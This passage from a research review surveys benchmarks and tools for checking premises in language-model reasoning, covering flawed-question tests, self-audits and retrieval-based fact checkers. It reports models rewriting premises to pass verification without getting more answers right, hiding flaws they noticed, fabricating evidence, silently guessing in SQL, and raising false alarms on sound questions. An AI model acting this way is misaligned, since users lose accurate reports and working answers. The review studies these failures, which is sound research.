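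Models can write premises for or against a claim on request, as DeepSeek did in Feng and Hunter's experiments. They can also revise their premises to pass verification without getting many more answers right. When Feng, Weir and colleagues showed a model the problems VeriCoT found in its reasoning and let it revise, the share of reasoning chains that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter and from 15.2% to 25.2% in tax law. The share of right answers fell by 1.7 percentage points on ProofWriter and rose by 1.4 in tax law. These results don't prove that the new premises were mere rationalisations, because a model can have good reasons that it first expressed badly.

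How much this matters depends on what the check is for. A sound argument supports its conclusion no matter who wrote it or when. Suppose a model says California has more people than Texas because California is more famous, and a checker then supplies the correct population figures. The user now has a right answer and a good reason to believe it, but can infer much less about how the model will do on the next question. A model that goes by fame might well say that New York has more people than Florida, which is wrong, and nobody could have predicted that error from the verified premises about California. Asking a model to list its assumptions before it answers at least puts the premises ahead of the conclusion, although the model may already be leaning towards an answer.

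## Getting models to flag doubtful premises

Premise flagging starts earlier than PARC, VeriCoT or Theoria, because the model itself marks a premise as false, missing or unverified before relying on it. The premise may come from the user's question or from the model's memory. Researchers have mostly studied premises in questions, because they can plant a flaw in a question and know what the model should object to.

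### Contradictory and incomplete questions

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, built a benchmark called PCBench from 1,200 mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. They planted errors in four ways:

- adding a premise that contradicts one already in the problem
- working out something that follows from the premises, altering it and inserting the altered version
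- supplying a partial solution with a mistake in it and asking the model to finish it
- supplying a worked solution with mistakes in it, then asking a related question that does not touch on them

Fifteen models received each flawed problem twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. Without the instruction, the models reported between 4.0% of the flaws (o4-mini) and 40.5% (DeepSeek-V3). With it, they reported between 53.5% and 77.9%. o4-mini reported 74.2%, so it was able to find most of the flaws it had previously left unreported. Models reported plain contradictions most often and mistakes in partial solutions least often.

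In one problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein, and her grandmother uses half. Mariah must have used 91 yards, but the researchers inserted a statement that she used 182. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the conflict, rechecked the numbers several times, and considered whether the problem contained a misprint or a bad translation. It finally decided that the quarter was a distraction. Its answer to the user gave a combined total of 364 yards and did not mention the conflict.

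The yarn problem shows why flawed premises lengthen reasoning. A model that assumes a problem has an answer keeps trying to reconcile contradictory statements. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 956 tokens for sound problems and 2,590 for flawed ones, but only 1,014 for flawed ones when told to check the premises. Across the eight reasoning models, answers to flawed problems were on average 2.4 times as long as answers to sound ones, and 1.6 times as long with the instruction. The instruction presumably let them object and stop once they had found the conflict. For the seven other models, the ratio rose from 1.4 to 2.0 with the instruction, probably because they did little checking until asked.

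Programming requests give similar detection rates. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, made three faulty versions of each of 600 programming problems. One version added misleading comments or hints, another left out a random detail such as a constant or an operator, and the third left out a detail that a scoring formula had ranked as important. Fifteen models recognised 12% to 57% of the faults unprompted and 46% to 81% when told to check. Most models' answers grew by about a tenth or less, so a faulty premise does not always lead to long reasoning. Some of the deleted details are easy to guess, and a programmer might prefer a sensible guess to a query.

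### False beliefs in the question

A user who believes something false will often build it into a question without contradicting anything else in it. To detect the error, the model has to know the facts. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim into questions at five strengths of presupposition. Applied to the Texas example, the five might look like this:

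1. Neutral: Does Texas have more people than California?
2. Mild: I think Texas has more people than California. Is that right?
3. Unequivocal: Which figures show that Texas has more people than California?
4. Writing request: Write an article on how Texas has more people than California.
5. Writing demand: Write a report proving that Texas has more people than California, and cite authoritative sources.

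The table shows how often six models rejected false claims and accepted true ones, averaged over the five strengths. For GPT-5 Mini, "off" means minimal reasoning.

| Model | False claims rejected, reasoning off → on | True claims accepted, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% → 58.1% | 64.2% → 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% → 67.2% | 76.8% → 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% → 66.3% | 80.0% → 77.3% |
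| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% → 68.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% → 73.2% | 70.4% → 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% → 73.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged. At the strongest level, they left 37% to 70% unchallenged. For the smaller Qwen model, part of the gain seems to come from general scepticism, because it also accepted fewer true claims. Reasoning also made models more likely to take a side. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a suitably neutral answer to 18.5% of the partly true claims without reasoning and only 5.0% with it.

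At the two writing levels, a model that supports a false claim may still have noticed that it is false, because someone who asks for an article in favour of a claim may want advocacy. Inventing evidence is harder to excuse. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, and found fabricated evidence in about 12%, almost all of it at the writing levels.

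In 57% of those 240 failures, the model voiced doubt in its reasoning and then endorsed the claim anyway, so noticing a problem doesn't guarantee acting on it. Because the sample contains only failures, we can't use it to estimate how often doubt leads to the right answer.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *MMPCBench*. They gave models 3,146 flawed questions, most of them with images, such as a question about the anatomy of the skull accompanied by a geometric diagram. For five reasoning models, they checked whether both the reasoning and the reply mentioned the flaw. On average, the reasoning identified 47% of the flaws, and the replies mentioned only 28%. The models failed to tell the user about an average of 46% of the flaws they had identified while reasoning, ranging from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao Seed 1.6. The five models noticed flaws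 at similar rates (42% to 51%), so they differed mainly in how often they told the user.

Some newer results are less favourable to reasoning than the presupposition study, which tested models from 2025. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks questions that presuppose an object that is not in the picture. Switching on reasoning lowered average accuracy across five models from 61% to 40%, because the models built up weak visual evidence into support for the absent object. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested requests for recommendations, such as one for a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue does not list type sizes. The models' objections were best at intermediate lengths of reasoning and got worse when the reasoning was very long.

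### Silent repairs

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models on translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It includes 1,800 flawed questions, each paired with the sound question it came from. In one example, a user asks about the "person with id 5", but the database has no table of persons. Instead of objecting, a model can silently read "person" as "actor" and write a query that runs without error. The user then gets a plausible result and no sign that the model had to guess.

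When the models were not warned about possible flaws, they detected 32% of them on average. Lin and colleagues classified 8,000 failures from all their tests, and in 73% the model had added an interpretation, value or substitute that neither the question nor the database supported. These additions are premises the model recalled or invented to fill a gap in the given ones. Some will match what the user meant, but the user has to be able to read SQL to check.

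Models are much better at detecting contradictions than missing constraints or ambiguities. When told that the question might contain errors, they detected 97% of internal contradictions, 61% of missing constraints and 24% of ambiguities. A model can find a contradiction by comparing two statements in the question, but to notice an ambiguity it has to consider readings other than its first.

Newer models flag more flawed premises unprompted. The detection rate rises from 26% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 16 models. But a model's rate can vary widely between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 26% of the flaws in PremiseSQL and 58% of those in RPCBench. On BullshitBench, a set of questions with nonsensical premises, it clearly rejected the premise 91% of the time, according to Arena, a site that ranks AI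 models. Among the 88 model configurations in Arena's results, the lowest rate is 2%, and Claude models take the top 11 places. *BullshitBench v2*, from petergpt, reports that the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 of 100 nonsense premises and partly challenged another 39.

Models have only recently begun to push back on nonsense regularly. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted nonsensical premises at least half the time. This improvement may help much less when someone asks an ordinary question based on an honest mistake. PCBench, MMPCBench, RPCBench, PremiseSQL and the programming benchmark come from overlapping teams at Jilin University that use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

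### False alarms on sound questions

PCBench's detection rates count only flawed problems, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Lin and colleagues guard against this by also testing the sound question in each pair. They used three prompts: one with no warning, one with a soft warning that the question may contain errors, and one with a strong warning that it contains a flaw. The strong warning is false for every sound question. The table gives the share of flawed questions in which each model detected the flaw, and the share of sound questions that it failed to judge valid (false alarms). In the prompt without a warning, Lin and colleagues did not ask the model to judge whether the question was valid.

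| Model | No warning: detected | Soft: detected | Soft: false alarms | Strong: detected | Strong: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2% | 70.6% | 1.0% | 92.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 9.4% | 93.2% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 13.0% | 85.3% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2% | 89.8% | 56.3% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% | 72.3% | 33.5% | 96.8% | 99.5% |
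| Average of 16 models | 31.9% | 67.2% | 17.4% | 93.1% | 67.9% |

The models' behaviour changed along with their verdicts. They wrote SQL for 99% of the sound questions without a warning, 90% with the soft warning and 52% with the strong one. Under the strong warning, Qwen3.5-397B wrote SQL for 0.4% of them. The strong warning is itself a false given premise, and most of the models accepted it more than half the time. Their high detection rates under it therefore partly reflect the same deference that leads them to accept other false premises.

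Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates a judge's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from its readiness to say yes. It measures the ability as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of flawed questions flagged, *F* is the share of sound questions flagged, and *z* converts each share to a position on a standard normal curve. A judge that cannot tell them apart scores 0. The averages in the table give about 1.4 for the soft warning and 1.0 for the strong one. Pooling models makes these values rough, but they suggest that the strong warning made models more suspicious without making them better judges. The choice of model matters more, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 2.9 with the soft warning.

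Half the questions in PremiseSQL are flawed, which is probably far more than most users would ask. If a share π of questions is flawed, the chance that a flagged question really has a flaw is

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

If one question in ten is flawed, about 30% of flags would be correct with the soft warning at the average rates, compared with 89% at Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates. With the strong warning, the average would fall to 13%, barely better than the 10% expected from flagging questions at random, and users would soon learn to ignore the flags.

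Models that aren't warned about flawed premises raise few false alarms but miss many flaws. In a control test for RPCBench, Chen and colleagues found that models raised false alarms on only 0.55% of clean requests and detected 49% of the flaws in matched requests. If one request in ten were flawed, about 91% of the models' objections would be correct. An unprompted objection is therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the premises are true.

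A more detailed checking procedure does not reliably reduce false alarms. *MARQ* (2026) describes a system that guides language models through a set of quality criteria for engineering requirements. With this guidance, Claude Opus 5 wrongly called sound requirements ambiguous 30% of the time on average, down from 59%. But it wrongly called them incorrect 22% of the time, up from 2%. This increase matters here because incorrectness is the criterion closest to a false premise.

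Showing a reviewer more material can have a similar effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of recommendations that came with increasingly detailed records of how someone had checked them. As the records became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one Qwen model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. For two Claude Opus models, it rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The overseers could still tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones about as well, so the added detail mainly made them readier to reject. A model that lists all its assumptions before judging them might become more suspicious in the same way.

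### Auditing a model's own premises

To flag the false Texas figure, a model would have to treat its own recalled premise as something that needs support. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025), in *Audit-of-Understanding*, propose a procedure for this that uses three prompts:

1. **Assume.** The model lists the facts, assumptions and subgoals that an answer needs, without solving the problem. The method labels each item as given, inferred or missing.
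2. **Audit.** The model judges whether the question states or clearly implies each item, and marks it as supported or missing. It must give a short reason and may not bring in outside knowledge. These verdicts override the earlier labels.
3. **Solve.** The model answers using only the supported items and cites them by number. If something essential is missing, it gives a conditional answer or explains why it cannot give an exact one.

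For the question about Texas and California, the list would contain the two population figures. Neither is in the question, so a strict audit would mark both as missing. This would keep the false figure of 39.53 million out of the answer, but also the correct figure for California, and the user would learn only that the answer depends on two unknown numbers. The procedure suits problems that supply their own facts. If the audit allowed outside knowledge, the model would be checking the figures it recalled against the same memory they came from.

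Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that under a perfect audit, no unsupported premise can influence the answer. This follows almost directly from the design. Their bound for an imperfect audit is more useful because it includes both kinds of mistake:

$$\text{extra error} \le \sum_i \beta_i\, u_i\, q_i + \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i\, \Delta_i$$

Here β is the chance of accepting an unsupported premise, *u* is the chance that premise *i* is unsupported, and *q* is the chance that the model uses the premise once accepted. In the second sum, α is the chance of rejecting a supported premise, *p* is the chance that the ideal answer needs the premise, and Δ is the most that omitting it can add to the error.

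Suppose Δ is 0.25 and a model lists two unsupported premises, which it will use if they pass the audit, and eight supported ones, which it needs. If the audit accepts 20% of unsupported premises and rejects 5% of supported ones, the bound is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A stricter audit that accepts 10% of unsupported premises but rejects 20% of supported ones raises the bound to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. When supported premises outnumber unsupported ones, as they usually will, a stricter audit can do more harm than good. The bound is a worst case and may be loose, so it is a better guide to the direction of the trade-off than to its size.

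The experiments tested three small models on school mathematics. With Mistral-7B, the procedure solved 48% of problems on GSM8K, 64% on MultiArith and 74% on SVAMP, 4 to 8 points more than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The headline gain of 45 points on MultiArith is over self-consistency, which samples 20 solutions and takes the most common answer. Self-consistency must have scored only about 19%, far below a single ordinary solution, although voting normally improves accuracy. The smaller gains are therefore more believable. They shrank further with Phi-3.5, the strongest of the three models. The results also measure correct answers on sound problems, not how often the audit judged a premise correctly.

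*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has models declare their assumptions in a structured format. A language model first extracts the initial facts, standing assumptions, constraints and goal from the problem, without seeing the solution. Another call then translates the solution into steps of four types. COMPUTE steps contain a calculation that a program can rerun, ASSUME steps declare a premise, DEDUCE steps draw an inference from named premises, and CONCLUDE steps give the answer. If a check fails, the original model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to five times.

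Extracting the context first should make it harder for the translator to excuse a mistake by inventing a premise. But the translation prompt then has the model combine the extracted assumptions with any others in the solution, so an assumption that the original model made up can enter the context used to check it. The checker also tests an ASSUME step only for consistency with that context. The false Texas figure conflicts with nothing in the question, so it would pass, as it could in VeriCoT.

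VeryTrace still improved results considerably on problems that include most of the facts needed to solve them. The fairest comparison uses Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, because the same model did both the solving and the checking.

| Task | Without VeryTrace | With VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 89.3% |
| Working out family relationships from stories | 36.0% | 70.0% |

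The gain in mathematics was two problems out of 30. A simpler method, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, did equally well on family relationships, at 70.3%. Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace without the separate extraction of context and without the mechanical checks, but not without the ASSUME steps, so their tests don't show how much declaring assumptions contributed.

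On grade-school mathematics from ProcessBench, the checker accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. Those rates cover errors of every kind, and such problems rarely involve false assumptions, so the rates give little evidence of how well the checker catches them. Declaring assumptions makes them easier for a person to find and look up, even when the automatic check passes them. The same is true of hidden premises exposed by an outside checker such as Theoria.

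### Premises a model is sure of

One objection to flagging is that a model can't flag a premise it has high confidence in. If it has full confidence in the false claim that Texas has 39.53 million people, it will list, audit and approve the figure. How far this limits flagging depends partly on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Claims that a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time.

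Even perfect calibration leaves some false premises unflagged. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model recalls 100 premises, 80 with 95% confidence and 20 with 60% confidence. About 4 premises in the confident group and 8 in the doubtful group are false. Flagging everything below 80% confidence catches 8 of the 12 false premises, along with 12 true ones. The model's confidence cannot distinguish the other 4 from the 76 true premises in the confident group, so catching them would require flagging everything. The objection is therefore right about confident errors, but flagging can still be useful because doubtful premises can contain most of the errors.

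The experiments on flagging offer only indirect evidence of how real models' errors divide. Sathyanathan and colleagues read failures from two models, and in 57% of them the reasoning included some expression of doubt that a better procedure might have used as a warning sign. The share could be quite different for premises a model recalls, since a user's false claim may prompt doubts that the model's own claim would not. Models may also express doubt about many true claims, which a sample of failures cannot show.

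PremiseSQL gives the objection more support. Models wrote SQL 99.9% of the time when they wrongly judged a flawed question valid, and withheld it completely 94% of the time when they correctly judged one invalid. They acted on wrong judgements at least as consistently as on right ones. But the format allowed only "true" or "false", so a model that was 60% sure had no way to express that. The format also put the SQL before the verdict, so some models may have approved a question because they had already answered it.

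That consistency contrasts with results on the image questions in MMPCBench, where models often noticed a flaw but did not mention it. Requiring an explicit verdict may help models act on the flaws they notice, though the two benchmarks differ too much to be sure. Training that rewards abstention might also help. Neither approach would help with flaws that the model does not notice.

A model can also state a false premise without believing it, since models in the TRACK experiments sometimes misstated facts they knew. If the wrong digit in the Texas figure is such a slip, asking the model for the population of Texas several times would probably produce 29.5 million more often than 39.5 million, and the disagreement would be a reason to flag the figure. But if the model gave 39.53 million every time, only a source outside the model could reveal the error.

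## Checking premises against retrieved sources

Grounding means checking a premise against a source outside the model, such as the Census Bureau's population figures. A checker can make a mistake at any point between reading a sentence in a chain of thought and reaching a verdict, including after it has found the right page.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Most systems go through some version of the five stages below, shown here for the original Texas argument.

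| Stage | Input | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out claims | The four steps | The two population figures | It skips a claim, or searches for a plan or an opinion |
| Rewrite each claim to stand alone | "Texas has 39.53 million people" and the question | "The U.S. state of Texas had 39.53 million residents in 2021" | It adds the wrong date, place or person |
| Search | The rewritten claim | A Census Bureau page giving 29,527,941 | It finds nothing, or a page about something else |
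| Compare | The claim and the page | The figures disagree | It misreads the page or relies on memory |
| Return a verdict | The comparison | Contradicted | It reports the contradiction as "not found" |

Many sentences in a chain of thought contain nothing to look up. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) counted only 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences in 13 long chains as checkable. A checker also has to decide whether to look up conclusions. Looking up step 3 would show that Texas does not have more people than California, but not which of the two figures was wrong.

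Rewriting is risky because the original step has no date. Suppose the argument had used the correct 2021 figure of 29.53 million and the checker assumed it referred to today. A recent page giving more than 31 million would then seem to contradict a true premise. Shared names cause similar errors. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) identifies a published test question that confuses the Renaissance painter Lorenzo Costa the Elder with his grandson, Lorenzo Costa the Younger.

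A search can miss evidence that uses different words from the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France". A checker needs three passages to confirm it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim.

Even a claim taken directly from a source can get lost. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, built a checker that compares short statements with a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. As a test, they gave it statements that a language model had extracted from those same Wikipedia articles. It confirmed 91.5% of them, so about one in twelve failed even though the source was in the collection. (Some of those statements may have been bad extractions.)

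### Errors after the evidence is found

Pavlíček and colleagues traced how a checker built on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters handled the evidence for 293 claims. They began with small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had selected, which made searching easy. A single search gave the model all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still gave correct verdicts on only 81% of claims from FEVER, a set based on Wikipedia, and 65% from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66% on AVeriTeC.

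The checker answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself gave that answer. In the other 18, the model gave a definite verdict, but an automatic safeguard changed it to "not enough information". One such claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The evidence included a sentence about the holiday honouring those contributions, and the model correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. The safeguard changed the verdict because it found no supporting passage.

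The team then replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, with archived web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss. Small differences between versions of this checker mean little, because the team had already used the claims during development and because repeating the same requests changed 20 of the 293 verdicts.

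### A medical verifier that searches as it judges

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a verifier, Med-TIV, to look up facts while it judges a chain of thought. Med-TIV receives a medical question and a complete chain. When it needs a fact, it writes a query, and a search engine returns three documents from a collection of about 24 million snippets of PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks. It can search any number of times before it outputs 1 if the chain has no errors or 0 if it has at least one.

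Its reward in training is the product of two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \times R_{\text{format}}$$

The first score is 1 if the verdict matches the label for the whole chain and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the output has the required structure and lower if it does not. Each of the two training rounds used 20,000 chains, chosen because the verifier judged them correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. The reward does not depend on the searches, so a correct verdict from memory gets the same reward as one based on a document.

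To test Med-TIV, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote up to 32 reasoning chains for each question. Med-TIV discarded the chains it judged faulty, and the most common answer among the rest became the final answer. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of a single chain and of two earlier medical reward models, Med-PRM and MedS³. Med-PRM uses the same document collection as Med-TIV but receives its documents only once, before it starts judging. MedS³ uses no documents.

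| Benchmark | Single chain | MedS³ | Med-PRM | Med-TIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.96% | 64.89% | 69.99% | 75.26% |
| MedMCQA | 56.56% | 58.91% | 62.36% | 64.70% |
| MMLU-Med | 76.96% | 80.53% | 80.99% | 85.58% |
| MedXpertQA | 12.15% | 12.90% | 13.51% | 16.04% |
| Average | 51.66% | 54.31% | 56.71% | 60.40% |

The paper's headline improvement of 32% on MedXpertQA is relative, from 12.15% to 16.04%. Part of the improvement also comes from voting. On MedQA, taking the most common answer without any verifier gave 66.38%, and Med-TIV added about 9 points to that. The gain over voting was only 1.4 points for AlphaMed, a medical model of the same size, and 0.7 points for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

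The paper's worked example involves a man with bladder cancer who loses some of his hearing a week after starting chemotherapy. The question is how the drug responsible works against the cancer. The chain of thought attributes the hearing loss to taxanes, a class of drugs that stabilise part of the cell's internal skeleton. Med-TIV searches for the side effects of cisplatin, confirms that they include hearing damage, and rejects the chain because cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA. But Med-TIV had named cisplatin as a common treatment before it searched. A verifier without that knowledge might have looked up the side effects of taxanes instead and found support for the wrong answer.

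### Separate tests for facts and inferences

Med-TIV gives one verdict on the whole chain, so a user has to read its explanation to learn whether a premise or an inference was at fault. SAFE, the system that Kwon and colleagues built, tests the two separately. (It is unrelated to the fact-checker of the same name that Google researchers published in 2024.) SAFE works on multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents, and it receives ten passages with each question. The reasoning model writes one step at a time, and each step has one of three labels:

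- **Attribution:** the step states one fact from one passage and cites that passage.
- **Logical:** the step makes one comparison, calculation or inference, using only earlier steps.
- **Final answer:** the step gives the answer and nothing else.

A separate verifier, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, checks each step before the reasoning model writes the next. It first rejects steps that are redundant or don't help reach an answer. For an attribution, it then looks for the fact in the passages; for a logical step, it checks whether the conclusion follows from the established facts. When a step fails, the verifier returns the type of error, an explanation and advice on what to do instead. The reasoning model can try again up to three times.

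One question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The reasoning model placed Lake Eden in New York, citing a passage about a community there called Eden. The same model approved this step when checking it, but SAFE's verifier rejected it because another passage places Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of multi-hop questions, averaged over five reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

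| Benchmark | No checking | Model checks itself | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 80.8 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| HotpotQA | 85.5 | 83.7 | 90.3 |
| MuSiQue | 63.9 | 63.3 | 75.6 |
| Average | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

SAFE helped stronger models less, raising accuracy on 300 questions from 85.0% to 88.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Kwon and colleagues had also removed the 3% to 14% of questions in each benchmark whose answers they could not trace through the passages, so the remaining questions are unusually well suited to this kind of checking.

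Catching false premises accounts for only part of the gain. Procedural errors, such as repeating a fact or going off topic, made up 64.1% of the errors SAFE detected. The verifier's advice also helped more than its explanations. Llama 3.1 8B got 66.6% of answers right without checking, 77.9% with only explanations and 85.4% with only advice. With full feedback, all five models scored between 84% and 87%, which suggests that the verifier was doing much of the reasoning for the weaker ones.

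SAFE treats its passages as true, so it would accept the false Texas figure if a passage contained it. Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, searches the web instead, so it can test recalled premises. It uses PARC's method to link each sentence to its premises. It then sends factual claims to Loki, an open-source fact-checker, and translates inferences into formulas for Z3, the solver that VeriCoT uses.

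In one example, a model must calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It recalls the launch year as 1992 and subtracts. The web search can catch the false year (Hubble was launched in 1990), while the solver tests whether the subtraction follows from the year given.

On the 13 annotated chains, ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the faulty sentences, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 65.8%, and 43.2% of its flags were correct, which gave it the better F1 score (47.0 to 38.6). ReasonDiag raises so many false alarms partly because it is designed to report a factual error whenever sources conflict or it finds none, and a logical error whenever a step leaves even a small assumption unstated. It is intended for a person who can check the evidence and dismiss bad flags. A filter that automatically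 rejected every flagged step would mostly reject good ones.

### Matching a claim to a given source

*SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 3 billion parameters to explain whether a document supports a claim. It covers only the comparison stage, after a source has been found. The model pairs parts of the claim with parts of the document and marks each pair as a match, a mismatch or not found. It then gives an overall label and a confidence score. If it rejects the claim, it also gives one of six error types and a suggested correction.

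In one example, the claim is that "60% of participants significantly improved", but the source reports only that 60% "showed improvement". SEVA matches the percentage, marks "significantly improved" as not found and suggests deleting "significantly". For the Texas claim, it should pair 39.53 million with the Census Bureau's figure of 29,527,941, mark a mismatch and label it a numerical exaggeration.

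SEVA is less accurate than the best checkers that give only a yes or no. On ClearFacts, a test of 1,590 claims, it had an average F1 score of 69.0 across the two labels. GPT-4o-mini scored 69.8 with the same output format, and MiniCheck, a yes-or-no checker with 7 billion parameters, scored 81.2. MiniCheck had more than ten times as many training examples, so SEVA's more detailed output may not be the cause of its lower score. SEVA also rejects too many claims, with a false-positive rate of 35.9%. Its overall label does not distinguish claims the document contradicts from claims the document does not mention, so a user has to read the paired passages to tell them apart.

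Yuan and colleagues report that training raised the quality score of these pairings from 0.917 to 0.997 out of 1. But the score depends on whether a pairing includes text from the claim and the source, keeps that text to a reasonable length and uses a valid label. It does not measure whether the pairing is right, so an incorrect pairing that meets these criteria would get full marks.

### The same checker with and without search

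Testing the same checker with and without retrieval is a fair way to measure what retrieval adds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) did this in *Retrieved but Not Read* for seven model configurations, using facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club an athlete plays for. The models judged both the outdated and the current version of each fact. The table shows that experiment's smallest and largest gains under controlled search, along with results for Med-TIV and SAFE.

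| Checker and task | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-TIV, selecting among a Qwen model's MedQA answers | 69.6% | 70.5% | 0.9 |
| Med-TIV, selecting among AlphaMed's MedQA answers | 76.1% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, judging recently changed facts | 58.4% | 85.4% | 27.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, judging recently changed facts | 51.0% | 93.1% | 42.1 |
| Three models with SAFE, one needed passage missing | 44.9% | 85.8% | 40.9 |

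Search added about a dozen correct answers on MedQA's 1,273 questions, which could be due to chance. Med-TIV's scores in this comparison also differ from those in its main results (75.3% with the Qwen model and 75.7% with AlphaMed), and the paper does not explain why. Most of Med-TIV's improvement over a single chain evidently came from training and voting rather than search.

The large gains come from tests in which the model could not have known the answer. Walters and colleagues chose facts that were too recent, and Kwon and colleagues removed a passage that they knew the search could find. MedQA mostly covers established medicine, much of which a language model will have seen in training. A simple calculation shows that search of the same quality could produce both results. Let *u* be the share of premises that the checker cannot judge from memory, *g* its accuracy on those premises when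 guessing and *s* its accuracy on them with search. Let *m* be the share of the other premises on which search turns a right verdict into a wrong one. Then

$$\text{gain} = u\,(s - g) - (1-u)\,m$$

Suppose a checker judges unfamiliar premises correctly 50% of the time by guessing and 90% of the time with search, but search causes errors on 1% of the premises it already knew. If the checker knows none of the premises, search adds 40 points to its accuracy. If it knows 95% of them, search adds only about 1 point. The benefit of retrieval therefore depends on the share of premises that are new to the checker, and a test that mixes familiar and unfamiliar facts will hide this.

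*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) finds the same problem in tests of search agents, where models could answer many of the questions without tools. On one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without tools and gained 49.4 points from search. MiniMax M2.5 had the best score without tools but gained only 28.5 points. A high score with search may therefore reflect knowledge from training.

Giving a checker a source also does not guarantee that its verdict depends on that source. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed the supporting evidence bit by bit and found that verdicts often stayed the same. As the evidence was removed, the model's internal state moved closer to its state when judging the claim from memory alone, although the shift was small on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. If a checker shares the false belief about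 Texas, it could approve the figure from memory while citing a page that did not affect its verdict.

### When the search finds nothing

A premise with no source can be true, and how likely it is to be false depends on how good the search is. Let π be the share of premises that are false, and let *n* with a subscript be the chance that a search finds nothing about a false or a true premise. Then

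$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{\pi\, n_{\text{false}}}{\pi\, n_{\text{false}} + (1-\pi)\, n_{\text{true}}}$$

Suppose one premise in five is false, and searches find nothing for half of the false premises and 15% of the true ones. About 45% of the premises marked "not found" are then false, close to the share that Jacovi and colleagues found in their sample of unsupported steps from REVEAL. If searches of a poorer collection find nothing for 40% of the true premises, the figure drops to 24%, and ReasonDiag's rule of treating missing sources as errors would be wrong for about three in four of these premises.

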